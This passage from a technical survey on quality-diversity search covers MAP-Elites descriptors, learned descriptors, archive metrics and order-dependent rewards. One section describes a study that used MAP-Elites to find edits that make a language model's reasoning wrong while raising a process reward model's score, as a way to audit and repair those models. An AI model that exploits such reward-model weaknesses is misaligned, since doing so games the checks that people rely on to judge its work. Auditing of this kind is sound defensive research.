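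The variant with two policies per cell also made significantly more progress than ordinary MAP-Elites on both gauntlets when it used final position. This supports the suspicion that a cell's elite is not always its best parent. Preferring novel parents made no significant difference, as with the other failed attempts to improve on choosing parents uniformly.

### Searching with two descriptors

A user who wants variety in direction can't simply switch the descriptor to final position, because the search would then collect direction patterns only by accident. Pugh, Soros and Stanley propose using both descriptors in the same search, one for the variety the user wants and the other to get past the deception.

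In MAP-Elites, this means keeping two grids. The algorithm takes an equal number of parents from each grid and tries to add every new policy to both, independently. In the example at the start of this section, Q would lose to P in the direction grid but keep its cell in the position grid. Q could then become a parent, and its descendants could later achieve much higher returns and take over cells in the direction grid.

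Merging the two descriptors would again create too many cells. Combining a position grid of 1,024 squares with the 1,024 direction patterns would produce over a million cells, while two separate grids would have 2,048 in total.

The best of the four combined methods was a version of novelty search with local competition that selected for a new final position, a new direction pattern, and a higher return than robots with similar direction patterns. It was among the best methods for QD-score on all three mazes and clearly the best on the asymmetric gauntlet. On the symmetric gauntlet, it tied with the version that used only final position but reached high scores much sooner.

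The second descriptor is a disadvantage if the only aim is to reach the goal. On the symmetric gauntlet, novelty search and novelty search with local competition made significantly more progress with final position alone than any of the combined methods did. The version with local competition did slightly better than plain novelty search, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.093).

Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, have a language model write many descriptors. The model proposes four moments in an episode, such as the gripper's first contact with a mug, and four quantities to measure, such as the gripper's position. Pairing each moment with each quantity gives 16 descriptors, each with its own grid. The search is a version of MAP-Elites that is more likely to select successful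 policies as parents.

The experiments used four simulated robot-arm tasks: grasping a mug, opening a drawer, turning on a tap and pushing a mug across a table. Each method had five runs per task and the same number of evaluations. On the grasping task, the 16 grids produced 403 successful grasps on average. A single grid produced 145 with a descriptor from the language model and 6 with one written by the researchers. A genetic algorithm without a descriptor produced none.

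Counting successes favours the method with the most grids, because it has the most room to store them. A fairer comparison sorts every method's successes into the cells of the researchers' own descriptor. By this measure, the gap is still wide on grasping, at 376 filled cells against 6, but nearly disappears on pushing. The 85,518 successful pushes in the 16 grids filled only 141 cells, compared with 138 for a single descriptor from the language model and 110 for the researchers' descriptor. On the tap task, every method filled nearly all of the 85 cells.

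Garrabé and colleagues explain the grasping result with a distinction similar to that between direction and final position. A "describing" descriptor records the differences the user cares about, but it may be very sparse. The gripper's position at first contact, for instance, has no value until the gripper touches the mug. A "driving" descriptor fills quickly and leads to early successes. They ran only 50 generations, and they expect that in longer runs a search with the researchers' descriptor would fill more of that descriptor's cells than a search with a single inferred descriptor. They also did not test several hand-written descriptors at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the language model chose better descriptors than an expert allowed 16 would have.

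### Learning the descriptor

The search can also learn its descriptor from the data it collects. The best-known method, AURORA, trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The input is a record of what the robot sensed during the episode, and the compressed numbers serve as the descriptor. AURORA retrains the network as the search goes on and recalculates the descriptors of all stored policies each time.

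Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, use this method to look for one policy with the highest possible return. They identify two weaknesses. The network can reconstruct its input well without placing similar policies close together, so small variations can take up a large part of the descriptor space. It also learns first from the poor policies found early in the search, and may later place better ones in a small part of that space. Their version, AURORA-XCon, addresses each problem with a separate change.

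The first change replaces the rebuilding task with a contrastive loss, a training target that pulls some examples together and pushes others apart. For each stored policy a, the algorithm draws two others at random. It labels the one with the closer return p and the other n. The loss is

max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

where d is the distance between two descriptors and m is a margin, which the algorithm sets in proportion to the smallest distance between any two stored policies. Suppose a has a return of 100, p has 110 and n has 250, and m is 0.5. If the descriptor of a lies 3 units from p and 2 from n, the loss is 1.5, and training moves p closer and n further away. If the distances are 1 and 4, the loss is zero. The network receives only the robot's sensor record, so it must find features in that record that go with high or low returns. In effect, the loss trains the descriptor to have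 the narrow range of returns that Pugh, Soros and Stanley describe.

The second change is an extinction every 50 rounds, in which the algorithm keeps the single best policy and a random 5 per cent of the archive, and deletes the rest. With 1,024 places, about 51 policies survive. Each round tests 512 policies, so a run of a million evaluations has about 39 extinctions. Extinctions clear out old training data, and Coiffard and colleagues also expect them to favour policies whose mutated copies spread quickly into the empty space.

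The experiments used two locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots (Walker and HalfCheetah) must run as fast as possible, and two deceptive mazes, AntMaze with a four-legged robot and Kheperax with a small wheeled one. Each method had 20 runs per task. The baselines included a genetic algorithm, the standard reinforcement learning method TD3, and JEDi, which uses MAP-Elites to pick promising targets for a reward-seeking search. MAP-Elites and JEDi used hand-written descriptors, which were foot contacts for running and final position for the mazes. On every task except Kheperax, MAP-Elites and both AURORA versions also used reinforcement learning to improve some of the new policies. The table gives the median across runs of each run's best return. In the mazes, a return of zero means that the robot reached the goal.

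| Method | Descriptor | Walker | HalfCheetah | AntMaze | Kheperax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | none | 1,345 | 4,722 | −15.8 | −12.1 |
| TD3 | none | 3,275 | 5,037 | −15.9 | not run |
| JEDi | hand-written | 1,226 | 4,977 | −11.2 | −11.9 |
| MAP-Elites | hand-written | 3,809 | 6,713 | −3.8 | 0 |
| AURORA | learned | 2,532 | 6,531 | −4.5 | 0 |
| AURORA-XCon | learned | 5,115 | 6,951 | −3.2 | 0 |

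AURORA-XCon beat MAP-Elites by 34 per cent on Walker and by about 4 per cent on HalfCheetah. Its Walker results varied widely between runs, with half of them falling within a range of about 2,800 points. On AntMaze, the difference was small compared with the spread between runs. All three archive methods solved the Kheperax maze, but AURORA needed one and a half times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites, and AURORA-XCon needed three times as many.

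Learned descriptors helped more when the hand-written descriptor was poorly aligned with reward. On the running tasks, the learned descriptor beat foot contacts, which carry little information about speed. In the mazes, where final position is closely aligned with reward, learned descriptors did only slightly better than final position, or worse. The 34 per cent gain was therefore over foot contacts, a hand-written descriptor that Pugh, Soros and Stanley would have expected to do poorly at finding one fast runner.

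Separate tests of the two changes support this. The contrastive loss improved both running tasks but slowed the search on Kheperax. This would be expected of a descriptor that groups policies by return because, like the distance-to-goal descriptor, it treats two places equally far from the goal as similar, even if a wall separates them. Extinctions helped in the mazes but not on the running tasks.

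Coiffard and colleagues also compared three hand-written descriptors on Kheperax, using ordinary MAP-Elites. The algorithm solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations when the descriptor was the robot's final position, and needed about 900,000 when it was the average readings of the robot's laser sensors. It failed when the descriptor was the share of time that the robot's bumpers touched a wall. The maze, reward and algorithm were the same each time, so the comparison shows that the choice of descriptor can decide whether a search succeeds.

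### Does learning remove the expert?

The strongest evidence that learned descriptors can replace expert-chosen ones also comes from Kheperax. AURORA received only the robot's five sensor readings, recorded at 50 moments in the episode, without its coordinates. It still solved the maze much sooner than MAP-Elites did with the laser averages, which came from the same sensors. A user who didn't know that position mattered could still have solved the maze with AURORA.

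As a baseline, Coiffard and colleagues ran MAP-Elites with a descriptor made of two randomly chosen readings from the robot's state. AURORA and AURORA-XCon, which learn their descriptors, did better than this baseline on every task except AntMaze, one of the two mazes. There, the random readings eventually did about as well, although more slowly and less reliably.

Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025) go further in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, claiming that their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the task. It uses a type of autoencoder that compresses each input and rounds the result to the nearest entry in a fixed-size list, the codebook. The network learns these entries from the training data, and they serve as the cells of a MAP-Elites grid. Every five rounds, the algorithm retrains the network, moves the cells and sorts the stored policies into them again. For the first thousand rounds,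 a new policy replaces the old one in its cell regardless of return, so that early high-return policies do not fix the shape of the grid.

The first test used a wheeled robot that had to reach as many places as possible, each as directly as it could. On an open floor, the learned grid and MAP-Elites with a hand-written position grid both covered nearly everything, but MAP-Elites had the higher QD-score. In an L-shaped room, the learned grid covered far more of the floor, because the hand-written grid included places that the robot could never reach. With a robot arm, the two methods covered the same share of poses when the joints moved freely, but the learned grid did better when some joints were restricted and the hand-written grid did not account for this.

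This is an advantage when nobody knows the limits of the behaviour space in advance. But the input to the network was a 64-by-64 image of the robot's last position. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis had already chosen final position as what matters, and the network only had to turn an image back into coordinates. For the arm, the input was the joint angles, which are what the test scored for variety. Neither experiment tests whether the method could find an aligned descriptor by itself, or how it handles a deceptive reward, since the reward in the robot experiment only favours short routes to wherever the robot ends.

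They acknowledge that input data and network design matter and that a poor design gives a poor grid. They also had to remove near-identical images from the training data because the network had become biased. When they ran the original AURORA with its published settings, they could not reproduce its published results, even after contacting its developers. It performed well only after they added two of their own changes, which suggests these methods need more tuning than their descriptions imply.

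A descriptor can also come from a mathematical definition of behaviour. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) starts from the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. It maps each pair to a long vector using random cosine functions and averages the vectors over the policy's episodes, so policies that spend their time in similar ways get similar averages. It then compresses these averages into a descriptor of a few numbers, giving more weight to policies with high returns, and updates the compression as the archive grows.

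A policy's expected return depends only on its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same measure have the same expected return. Compressing the measure to a few numbers discards much of it, so policies with the same descriptor may have different expected returns.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with the same search using hand-written descriptors on six simulated robots, with three runs each. AutoQD had the higher QD-score on all six, even when they calculated the score on the hand-written grid, and its score was about twice as high on the four-legged Ant. But on a measure that multiplies the average return by the effective number of distinct policies, the hand-written descriptors scored higher on HalfCheetah (2.07 to 1.35) and Walker2d (9.08 to 7.22). On HalfCheetah, AutoQD had collected many different policies that slid forward slowly through small joint movements, and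 few of them performed well. On Walker2d, the learned descriptor put too much weight on the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg.

All these methods still leave some choices to an expert. With AURORA-XCon, the expert chooses the sensor record, the number of descriptor values, and whether to use the contrastive loss or extinctions, which help on different kinds of task. With AutoQD, the expert chooses how far apart two states must be to count as different and how many values to keep. With Garrabé and colleagues' method, the expert chooses which quantities the language model can measure and the form of the robot's movements. These choices are usually easier than writing a good descriptor by hand, and a mistake in them may do less harm. But someone who knows that position is what matters in a maze can still do better by using position as the descriptor.

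A good descriptor also can't help if the mutations rarely produce a new behaviour. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) specified a descriptor for each environment, as usual, but their search mutates a code of 50 numbers instead of a network's weights. The code selects which behaviour is produced by a controller they had first trained, without any reward, on a large set of recorded movements.

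The gain was modest on simple running tasks. On harder tasks, including maze navigation and moving a cube with a robot arm, every method that searched over network weights ended up close to zero, while the search over codes kept filling its archive with good policies. A network pretrained with the task's reward on the same recordings also failed, so the data alone do not explain the difference. In the corridor estimate, the change raised p, the chance that a mutated copy reaches a new cell.

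## What coverage and the QD-score measure

A search can cover a maze in three senses. Its stored policies may together end in every cell, a single policy may visit every place in one episode, or the search may have tried every possible history (sequence of moves). MAP-Elites with final position as its descriptor aims only for coverage in the first sense.

### End points, visits and histories

Suppose a robot starts in the corner of a floor of ten by ten squares, and the archive has one cell per square. Policies that each drive the robot directly to a different square can fill the archive, and none of them needs to cross more than 19 squares. A policy that sweeps the whole floor in one episode fills only the cell for the square where the robot stops, because the descriptor contains only the last position. Likewise, if the robot drives across the goal and stops further on, only the square where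 it stopped counts.

Visiting everything in one episode is a separate problem, and it usually takes memory. At a junction, a policy that reacts only to the robot's current position must turn the same way every time or choose at random, while one with memory of the episode can take the branch it has not tried. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) studied agents that try to spread their time as evenly as possible over all states. They showed that when only one episode counts, policies without memory generally fall short of the best result, while deterministic policies with memory can reach it. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case. In the experiments of *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023), a baseline needed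 at least ten pooled episodes to cover all the states, whereas the paper's own method needed one.

Trying every history is infeasible even on small floors. An agent that makes 20 moves with four options each time has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences, and a million evaluations would try fewer than one in a million of them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to work out the rule behind a reward from records of the states an agent passed through. Because the number of possible histories grows in the same way there, its method queries only the pairs of histories that best separate the remaining candidate rules.

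### Three numbers for one archive

Papers on quality-diversity usually report three numbers, which *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines side by side. Coverage is the share of cells that hold an elite. The QD-score, the sum of the elites' returns, counts an empty cell as zero. The best return is the highest return of any elite. Here are three imaginary archives of 100 cells, in a task where a return of 1.0 means that the robot reached the goal:

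| Archive | Contents | Coverage | QD-score | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 elites at 0.5 | 100% | 50 | 0.5 |
| B | 39 elites at 0.9 and one at 1.0 | 40% | 36.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 100 elites at 0.361 | 100% | 36.1 | 0.361 |

Archive A has higher coverage and a higher QD-score than archive B, but only B contains a policy that solves the task. Archives B and C have the same QD-score but differ in most other respects. A similar mismatch occurred in the asymmetric gauntlet of 2016, where the two descriptors gave similar QD-scores but search with the direction descriptor made much less progress.

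Whether A or B has the higher QD-score also depends on where the scale of returns starts. If every return falls by 0.3, A's QD-score drops to 20 and B's to 24.1, so B now leads, although no policy has changed. Adding a constant to every return raises the QD-score by that constant for each filled cell, which favours the archive with more filled cells. The original maze reward is 300 minus the distance to the goal, so raising the 300 to 1,000 would add 700 points per filled cell.

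Storing a policy with a negative return in an empty cell lowers the QD-score. *Approximating Gradients* therefore subtracts the lowest possible return from each elite's return, and other papers rescale returns between the worst and best on record. Both methods remove the penalty, but researchers still have to choose the zero point. If they use the worst return that any run produced, one very bad policy increases every filled cell's contribution to the score.

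Coverage has a similar problem with its denominator. Mouret and Clune wanted to divide by the number of cells that some policy could fill, since a cell inside a wall should not count against a search. That number is unknown, so they estimated it by counting every cell that any run of any algorithm had filled. This estimate leaves out any region that no run reached, whether or not a robot could reach it. If every search in a comparison stops at the same difficult passage, one of them can still score 100 per cent.

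Mouret and Clune also proposed two measures that divide each elite's performance by that of the best known elite for its cell. Global reliability averages these ratios over all the cells that any run filled, counting a cell the run left empty as zero. Precision averages them over only the cells the run filled. If A and B are the only archives in the comparison, B has a precision of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.40, and A scores 0.82 on both. Sixty of A's cells have a ratio of 1 only because B left them empty, even if 0.5 is a poor return for those cells.

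In practice, one algorithm can have higher coverage while another has higher precision. *Optimisation and Illumination of a Real-world Workforce Scheduling and Routing Application* (2018) compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. MAP-Elites often covered more than 70 per cent of the cells, while the ordinary algorithm converged on a single solution and covered very few. But the ordinary algorithm, which used all its evaluations on those few cells, had the highest precision.

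### What a full archive leaves open

An elite's return is only a lower bound on the best return possible in its cell, which may be much higher. For example, the 2016 direction grids filled up with robots trapped near the start, even though far better policies existed for the same cells.

Suppose the return is the number of coins the robot collects, out of ten, and the descriptor is still the final position. Policies that end on a given square may have collected any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of coins. If the first policy to stop there collected two, it fills the cell, and the cell's contribution to coverage stays the same whether or not the search later finds a policy that collects all ten. The archive also has no record of the other combinations, not even of a one-coin policy that a small change would have turned into a ten-coin policy.

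### What filling cells can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, worked out which guarantees an archive can support. A process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning, and a rule such as taking the mean combines the step scores into one score for the whole solution. They used MAP-Elites to look for weaknesses in such models, starting from a correct solution and searching for edits that make the final answer wrong but raise the score. The descriptor is the type and size of the edit, with five values each, so the archive has 25 cells. The severity of a cell is the largest rise in score that any edit of that type and size could cause. Severity corresponds to return in a maze, and the worst weakness missed corresponds to the best policy missed.

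They separate three counts that "coverage" could refer to:

- Visitation coverage is the share of cells where the search tested at least one edit.
- Exploit coverage is the share where it found an edit that works.
- Robustness coverage is the share where, after retraining the model, someone has established an upper limit on the severity.

Their finite-cell guarantee uses only robustness coverage. Suppose that a share ρ of the cells has a severity of at most ε after the repair, and that U is a limit for all the other cells, allowing for any harm the repair did there. Then:

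average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U

share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

ρ controls the average and the number of bad cells, but not the bound for the worst cell, which depends on U. No better rule exists. If every cell is equally severe and the repair fixes all but one of them perfectly, the worst case is unchanged, however close ρ is to 1.

Shihab and Afrin illustrated this with an artificial landscape of 576 cells (24 by 24), each with a known severity. It has a few smooth peaks among many harmless cells, and the highest severity is 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid by moving one cell at a time from cells it had already filled. At several points, Shihab and Afrin set the severity of every filled cell to 0.0167 and looked at the highest severity left in the grid. The last column of the table gives the value expected if this maximum shrank in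 proportion to the share of cells still empty.

| Evaluations | Share of cells filled | Worst severity left | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 0.998 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations, the search filled about 155 more cells, but the worst case did not change because the most severe remaining cell was not among them. At 96 per cent coverage, the first formula gives an average severity of at most about 0.04, while one cell still had a severity of 0.62.

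The experiment mainly checks the bookkeeping. The guarantee was bound to hold because each cell has a single severity and the repair is assumed to work. Real cells contain many possible edits, and finding one does not limit how severe the others can be.

The measures disagree in tests on real process reward models, as they do for the three imaginary archives. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with mean scoring had working exploits in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest raised the score by 0.294. A model from the RLHFlow project had exploits in all 25 cells, but the largest raised the score by only 0.005. The RLHFlow model would look far more vulnerable if judged by exploit coverage alone.

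A bound on the worst case must account for where the gaps are. Shihab and Afrin prove that if severity changes by at most L per unit of distance between edits, and every possible edit lies within a distance r of one that the auditors have tested and found to have severity at most ε, then no edit has severity above ε + Lr.

The same reasoning gives a useful bound for the original maze reward. Moving the end point by one unit changes the return by at most one point, so L is 1. A floor of 300 by 300 units divides into 900 cells of 10 by 10. If every cell holds a policy, every possible end point is within about 14 units of a stored one, so no policy can beat the best elite by more than about 14 points. If 36 cells (4 per cent) are empty, this margin rises to only about 16 points when they are scattered singly, but to about 41 when they form a six-by-six block around the goal. In the second case,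 an archive whose best elite scores 260 in the dead end could be missing a policy that scores 300 at the goal.

This bound holds because the maze reward depends only on the end point. In the coin example, two policies can stop on the same spot and differ by ten points, so no value of L works. Shihab and Afrin's theorem has the same condition. Distances must account for everything that affects the severity, and distances between cell labels do not limit the variation inside a cell.

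### Criticisms of the QD-score and proposed replacements

Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022) object that one number can't describe an archive. In *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, they set out to standardise the field's tests by defining walking tasks for six simulated robots and a set of measures. Their AIhub article of the same name (2022) explains that a large, varied population of poor agents can have the same QD-score as a small population of good ones.

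They recommend plotting an archive profile, a curve showing how many cells have an elite with at least a given return. For archive A, the curve stays at 100 up to a return of 0.5 and then drops to zero. For B, it stays at 40 up to 0.9 and at 1 from there to 1.0. The height at the left end is the coverage, and the point where the curve reaches zero is the best return. The area under the curve is proportional to the QD-score and here equals it, at 100 × 0.5 = 50 for A and 40 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 36.1 for B.

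Their other criticism is that the usual numbers come from a single episode per policy. Many simulators vary the starting pose at random, so the same network may end somewhere else in another episode. MAP-Elites keeps whichever policy scored best, which favours lucky ones. Flageat and colleagues therefore ran every stored policy 50 more times, averaged its returns and descriptors, and sorted the policies into a new, "corrected" archive. On a task where a four-legged robot had to reach as many places as possible, MAP-Elites and CVT-MAP-Elites lost up to 80 per cent of both coverage and QD-score. Random search, which doesn't favour lucky policies, found few solutions, but their results were more consistent when they were run again.

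Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, evaluate each policy 512 times and take the median instead of the average. They use these repetitions only to measure the archive, not to guide the search. A large gap between the original archive and the re-evaluated one means that the stored policies do not reliably end in the cells they fill, so coverage overstates how many end points they can reliably reach.

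Other proposals address the cells. Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022), in *A Discretization-free Metric for Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms*, point out that QD-scores from grids of different resolutions can't be compared. If every elite has a return of 0.5, a full grid of 100 cells scores 50 and a full grid of 400 scores 200.

Their alternative imagines a user who asks for a particular behaviour and accepts a near miss at a price. The program draws many target descriptors at random, and for each one picks the stored policy with the highest value of

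return − θ × distance from the target

with both quantities scaled by their ranges, and with θ, the price of a miss, varying from 0 to 1. A policy with a return of 0.9 at a distance of 0.3 is worth 0.75 when θ is 0.5 and 0.6 when θ is 1. It therefore beats an exact match with a return of 0.7 in the first case and loses to it in the second. The average over all targets and prices is the continuous QD-score. On a standard six-dimensional test function, MAP-Elites scored 0.79 after 90,000 evaluations, against 0.61 for evenly spread sampling. BOP-Elites, which uses a statistical model to choose what to test, also reached 0.79, after only 700 evaluations.

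In *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) score a set of policies by letting each one contribute to the descriptor space around it. The contribution shrinks with distance, following a bell curve. The value at any point is the largest contribution there, and the score is the integral of these values over the whole space. As the bell curves narrow, this score approaches the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, up to a constant factor. Because the score has no cell borders, a program can improve it by following gradients when the return and the descriptor are both differentiable.

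*Dominated Novelty Search* warns that, for methods that keep no grid, summing the returns of all stored policies could favour a dense cluster of good ones, so it sorts every method's policies into the same grid before scoring them. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports coverage on a fixed set of 512 or 1,024 cells, the mean and best returns, and the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours without using cells.

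These measures depend less on cell size, but they still compare policies by their descriptors. If the descriptor is final position, two robots that stop on the same spot count as identical.

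## Rewards that depend on the order of events

In the original maze, two robots that finish in the same spot can be treated as identical, because the final position determines the return. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) points out that coverage and QD-score rise in proportion in a deceptive maze of this kind. This no longer holds when the return also depends on what the robot did on the way and in what order.

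In an example from *Policy Dispersion in Non-Markovian Environment* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. If the request comes after the delivery, the robot earns nothing, even though the same two events have happened and it may be in the same room. An ordinary ("Markovian") reward depends only on the current state and action, whereas this one depends on the history of states and actions. Qu and colleagues argue that earlier methods for finding varied policies, including MAP-Elites, neglect the parts of the history that affect the reward. Standard test problems give researchers little reason to account for that history. In the three benchmark tasks of *Assessing Quality-Diversity Neuro-Evolution Algorithms Performance in Hard Exploration Problems* (2022), the descriptor is the agent's final state.

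### A key, a chest and 21 squares

Imagine a 21-square maze shaped like a plus sign, with a centre square and four arms of five squares each. The squares of the west arm are W1 to W5, counting outwards from the centre, and the other arms follow the same naming. The agent starts in the centre and has 30 moves. On each move, it either steps to a neighbouring square or waits. A key lies on W5, and the agent picks it up on arrival and keeps it. A chest on E5 opens once, when the agent first reaches it, and gives a reward of 10 if the agent has the key and 1 if it doesn't. There are no other rewards, so every policy has a return of 0, 1 or 10.

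The best plan is to walk five squares west, then ten squares east, and open the chest on move 15, so the agent has to cross W1 to W4 in both directions. A rule based only on the agent's position can't do this reliably, because it makes the same move on W1 every time unless it moves at random. The simplest policy that can solve the task reliably is a fixed list of 30 moves, so every policy in this maze is such a list, and a mutation changes a few of its entries.

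With the final square as the descriptor, MAP-Elites has 21 cells. A policy that walks straight to the chest collects 1 on move 5 and can then finish on any square, because no square is more than ten moves from E5. Every cell can therefore hold an elite worth 1, which gives a coverage of 100 per cent and a QD-score of 21. A policy that fetches the key first has 15 moves left after opening the chest, so it can also finish on any square. Every cell could therefore have held an elite worth 10, and the highest possible QD-score is 210.

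### How the archive loses the key

The stepping stone to the reward of 10 is a policy that has fetched the key but not yet reached the chest, and its return is 0. The archive can lose this policy by not admitting it or by replacing it later.

More often, MAP-Elites rejects the policy with the key. A policy that takes the key and steps back to W4 lands in a cell that probably already has an elite, a policy that walked four squares west and stopped. Both have a return of 0, and a new policy needs a higher return to replace the elite, so MAP-Elites discards the one with the key. The same happens on W3, on W2 and in the centre, but not on W5, because any policy that finishes there has picked up the key.

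A policy that opens the chest first, walks ten squares west and stops on W5 has a return of 1, so it replaces even the elite there. A key-fetcher that happened to reach another cell, such as N3, while that cell was empty is replaced in the same way.

When policies are lists of moves, chest-first policies are much more likely to spread back to W5 before the key-fetcher there completes its route. They advance in small steps, because each square they spread to holds an elite with a reward of 0, which they replace with their reward of 1. By the corridor estimate, with the same success probability of 0.01 and 21 filled cells, each step takes about 2,100 evaluations, so the ten steps from E5 back to W5 take about 21,000. The key-fetcher also has ten steps to go, but the archive stores none of the policies in between. If it needs all ten steps in one mutation, its chance per try is 1 in 10²⁰, the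 same as that of the hill climber in the dead end.

The odds would be different for other kinds of policy. A neural network that senses whether it holds the key might need only one changed weight to turn round and head for the chest, and then the key-fetcher could easily win.

If the policy worth 10 does win, it can't lose its cell, and mutated copies that finish in other cells replace the elites worth 1 until the QD-score reaches 210. If it loses, then once every cell holds a policy worth 1, only a policy worth 10 can enter the archive, so the 21 elites stay the same until a single mutation produces one.

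How long that takes depends on which 21 policies got there first. A policy that walks straight to the chest and waits there needs at least 15 of its 30 moves changed at once to earn a return of 10. A policy that opens the chest, walks to W5 and walks back to E5 needs only one change. If a mutation replaces its first step with a wait, it stops one square short of the chest, goes west for the key, and opens the chest when it returns. But MAP-Elites keeps the unmutated policy only if it was the first policy worth 1 to finish on E5, and a policy that walks straight there in five moves is much more likely to be first.

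Coverage is 100 per cent whichever side wins. The best return is either 1 or 10, but the difference helps only a user who knows that the chest can give 10. To anyone else, a full archive in which every elite has the same return may look like a finished search.

### Recording the task state

Adding a key flag to the descriptor, to record whether the agent holds the key at the end, doesn't solve the problem. This gives 41 reachable cells, two for each square except W5, where the agent always has the key. Within 25 moves, a policy can open the chest, then collect the key, then finish on any square. It lands in the same cell as a policy that only collects the key and finishes there, and replaces it because it earns a reward of 1 rather than 0. The search can fill all 41 cells without ever finding a policy that opens the chest with the key.

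What the cell has to record is the task state, the part of the past that still affects future reward. In this maze, that is whether the agent holds the key and whether the chest is still closed. It is convenient to add how the chest was opened, which gives four statuses:

- chest closed, no key: 19 squares, since W5 supplies the key and E5 opens the chest
- chest closed, key in hand: 20 squares, all but E5
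- chest opened without the key: 21 squares
- chest opened with the key: 21 squares

That makes 81 reachable combinations of square and status. Policies worth 1 now have separate cells, so they can't displace the key-fetcher. When the key-fetcher steps back to W4, it enters an empty cell, and the search can then extend its route one square at a time. The route takes 15 steps, five west and ten east. With at most 81 filled cells and the same probability of 0.01, each step takes at most 8,100 evaluations on average, or 121,500 in all.

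The split between chests opened with and without the key is optional. The agent can't earn more reward once the chest is open, so the two statuses could share cells, leaving 60. The key-fetcher is just as safe with 60 cells, but the archive can then fill completely without a solution. The table shows how good each archive can look before any policy has opened the chest with the key.

| Descriptor | Reachable cells | Coverage without a solution | QD-score without a solution | Highest possible QD-score | Can a 1 displace the key-fetcher? |
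|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final square | 21 | 100% | 21 | 210 | yes |
| Square and key flag | 41 | 100% | 41 | 230 | yes |
| Square and task state | 60 | 100% | 21 | 210 | no |
| Square, task state and how the chest opened | 81 | 74% | 21 | 231 | no |

With 81 cells, each cell has exactly one possible return, so the descriptor is again aligned with the reward and a full archive must contain a solution. With 60 cells, a full archive may not contain a solution, but the search can still find one from there.

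The more of the event history the reward uses, the larger the archive must be. If a task rewards only completing events in one fixed order, a counter of the agent's progress through them is enough. If the reward depends on which events have happened, the descriptor must distinguish every subset of them. If it depends on their exact order, the descriptor must distinguish every possible sequence.

| Number of events | Statuses for one fixed order | Statuses for any subset | Statuses for any order |
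|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 326 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 9,864,101 |

The number of cells is at most the number of squares times the number of statuses. For ten events in the plus-shaped maze, the maximum is 231, 21,504 or about 207 million, depending on how status is defined.

The fixed-order counter adds little overhead, but somebody has to know the order. Research on history-dependent rewards uses the same device. Qu and colleagues describe earlier work that writes the reward rule as a logical formula and converts it into an automaton, a small machine whose state tracks what has happened so far. Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state makes the reward Markovian.

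### Go-Explore

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the prediction, which would mean filling an archive under an order-dependent reward and checking whether the returns stay low. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from searches that include some of the task state in their cells to make exploration easier.

The best-known method is Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) developed for two Atari games that reinforcement learning had failed to solve. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple, collecting keys that open doors, and may need hundreds of exact actions to get from one reward to the next. Pitfall has 32 treasures scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions lose the player points.

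Go-Explore is related to MAP-Elites, but its cells hold game states and the action sequences that lead to them, instead of policies. The algorithm picks a cell, restores the game to the saved state, and takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time. It then looks up the cell of every state the agent passed through. If the cell is empty, the algorithm stores the state. Otherwise, the new state replaces the old one if it has a higher score, or the same score after fewer steps. A second phase uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network on the best sequences, so that the final policy can cope with random disturbances. Training begins near the end of a sequence and gradually moves the starting point back.

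The replacement rule creates the same risk as in the plus-shaped maze, because a quicker route to a room may have skipped the key. Ecoffet and colleagues allow for this. When a cell gets a new state, they reset the counts that make the algorithm select that cell less often, since the new state may be a better stepping stone. They also never splice a better route to one cell into the stored routes that pass through it, because the rest of the route may no longer work. Dang and colleagues' shortest-path proof relied on this splicing being safe.

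They tried two kinds of cell on Montezuma's Revenge. One was the screen image shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with nine levels of grey. The other combined the agent's position, the room, the level of the game, and the rooms where the agent had found the keys it was holding, so it included much of the task state.

| Montezuma's Revenge, 2019 | Shrunken picture | Position, room, level and keys |
|---|---|---|
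| Rooms found | 35 | 238 |
| Levels solved | level 1 in 57 of 100 runs | 9.1 on average |
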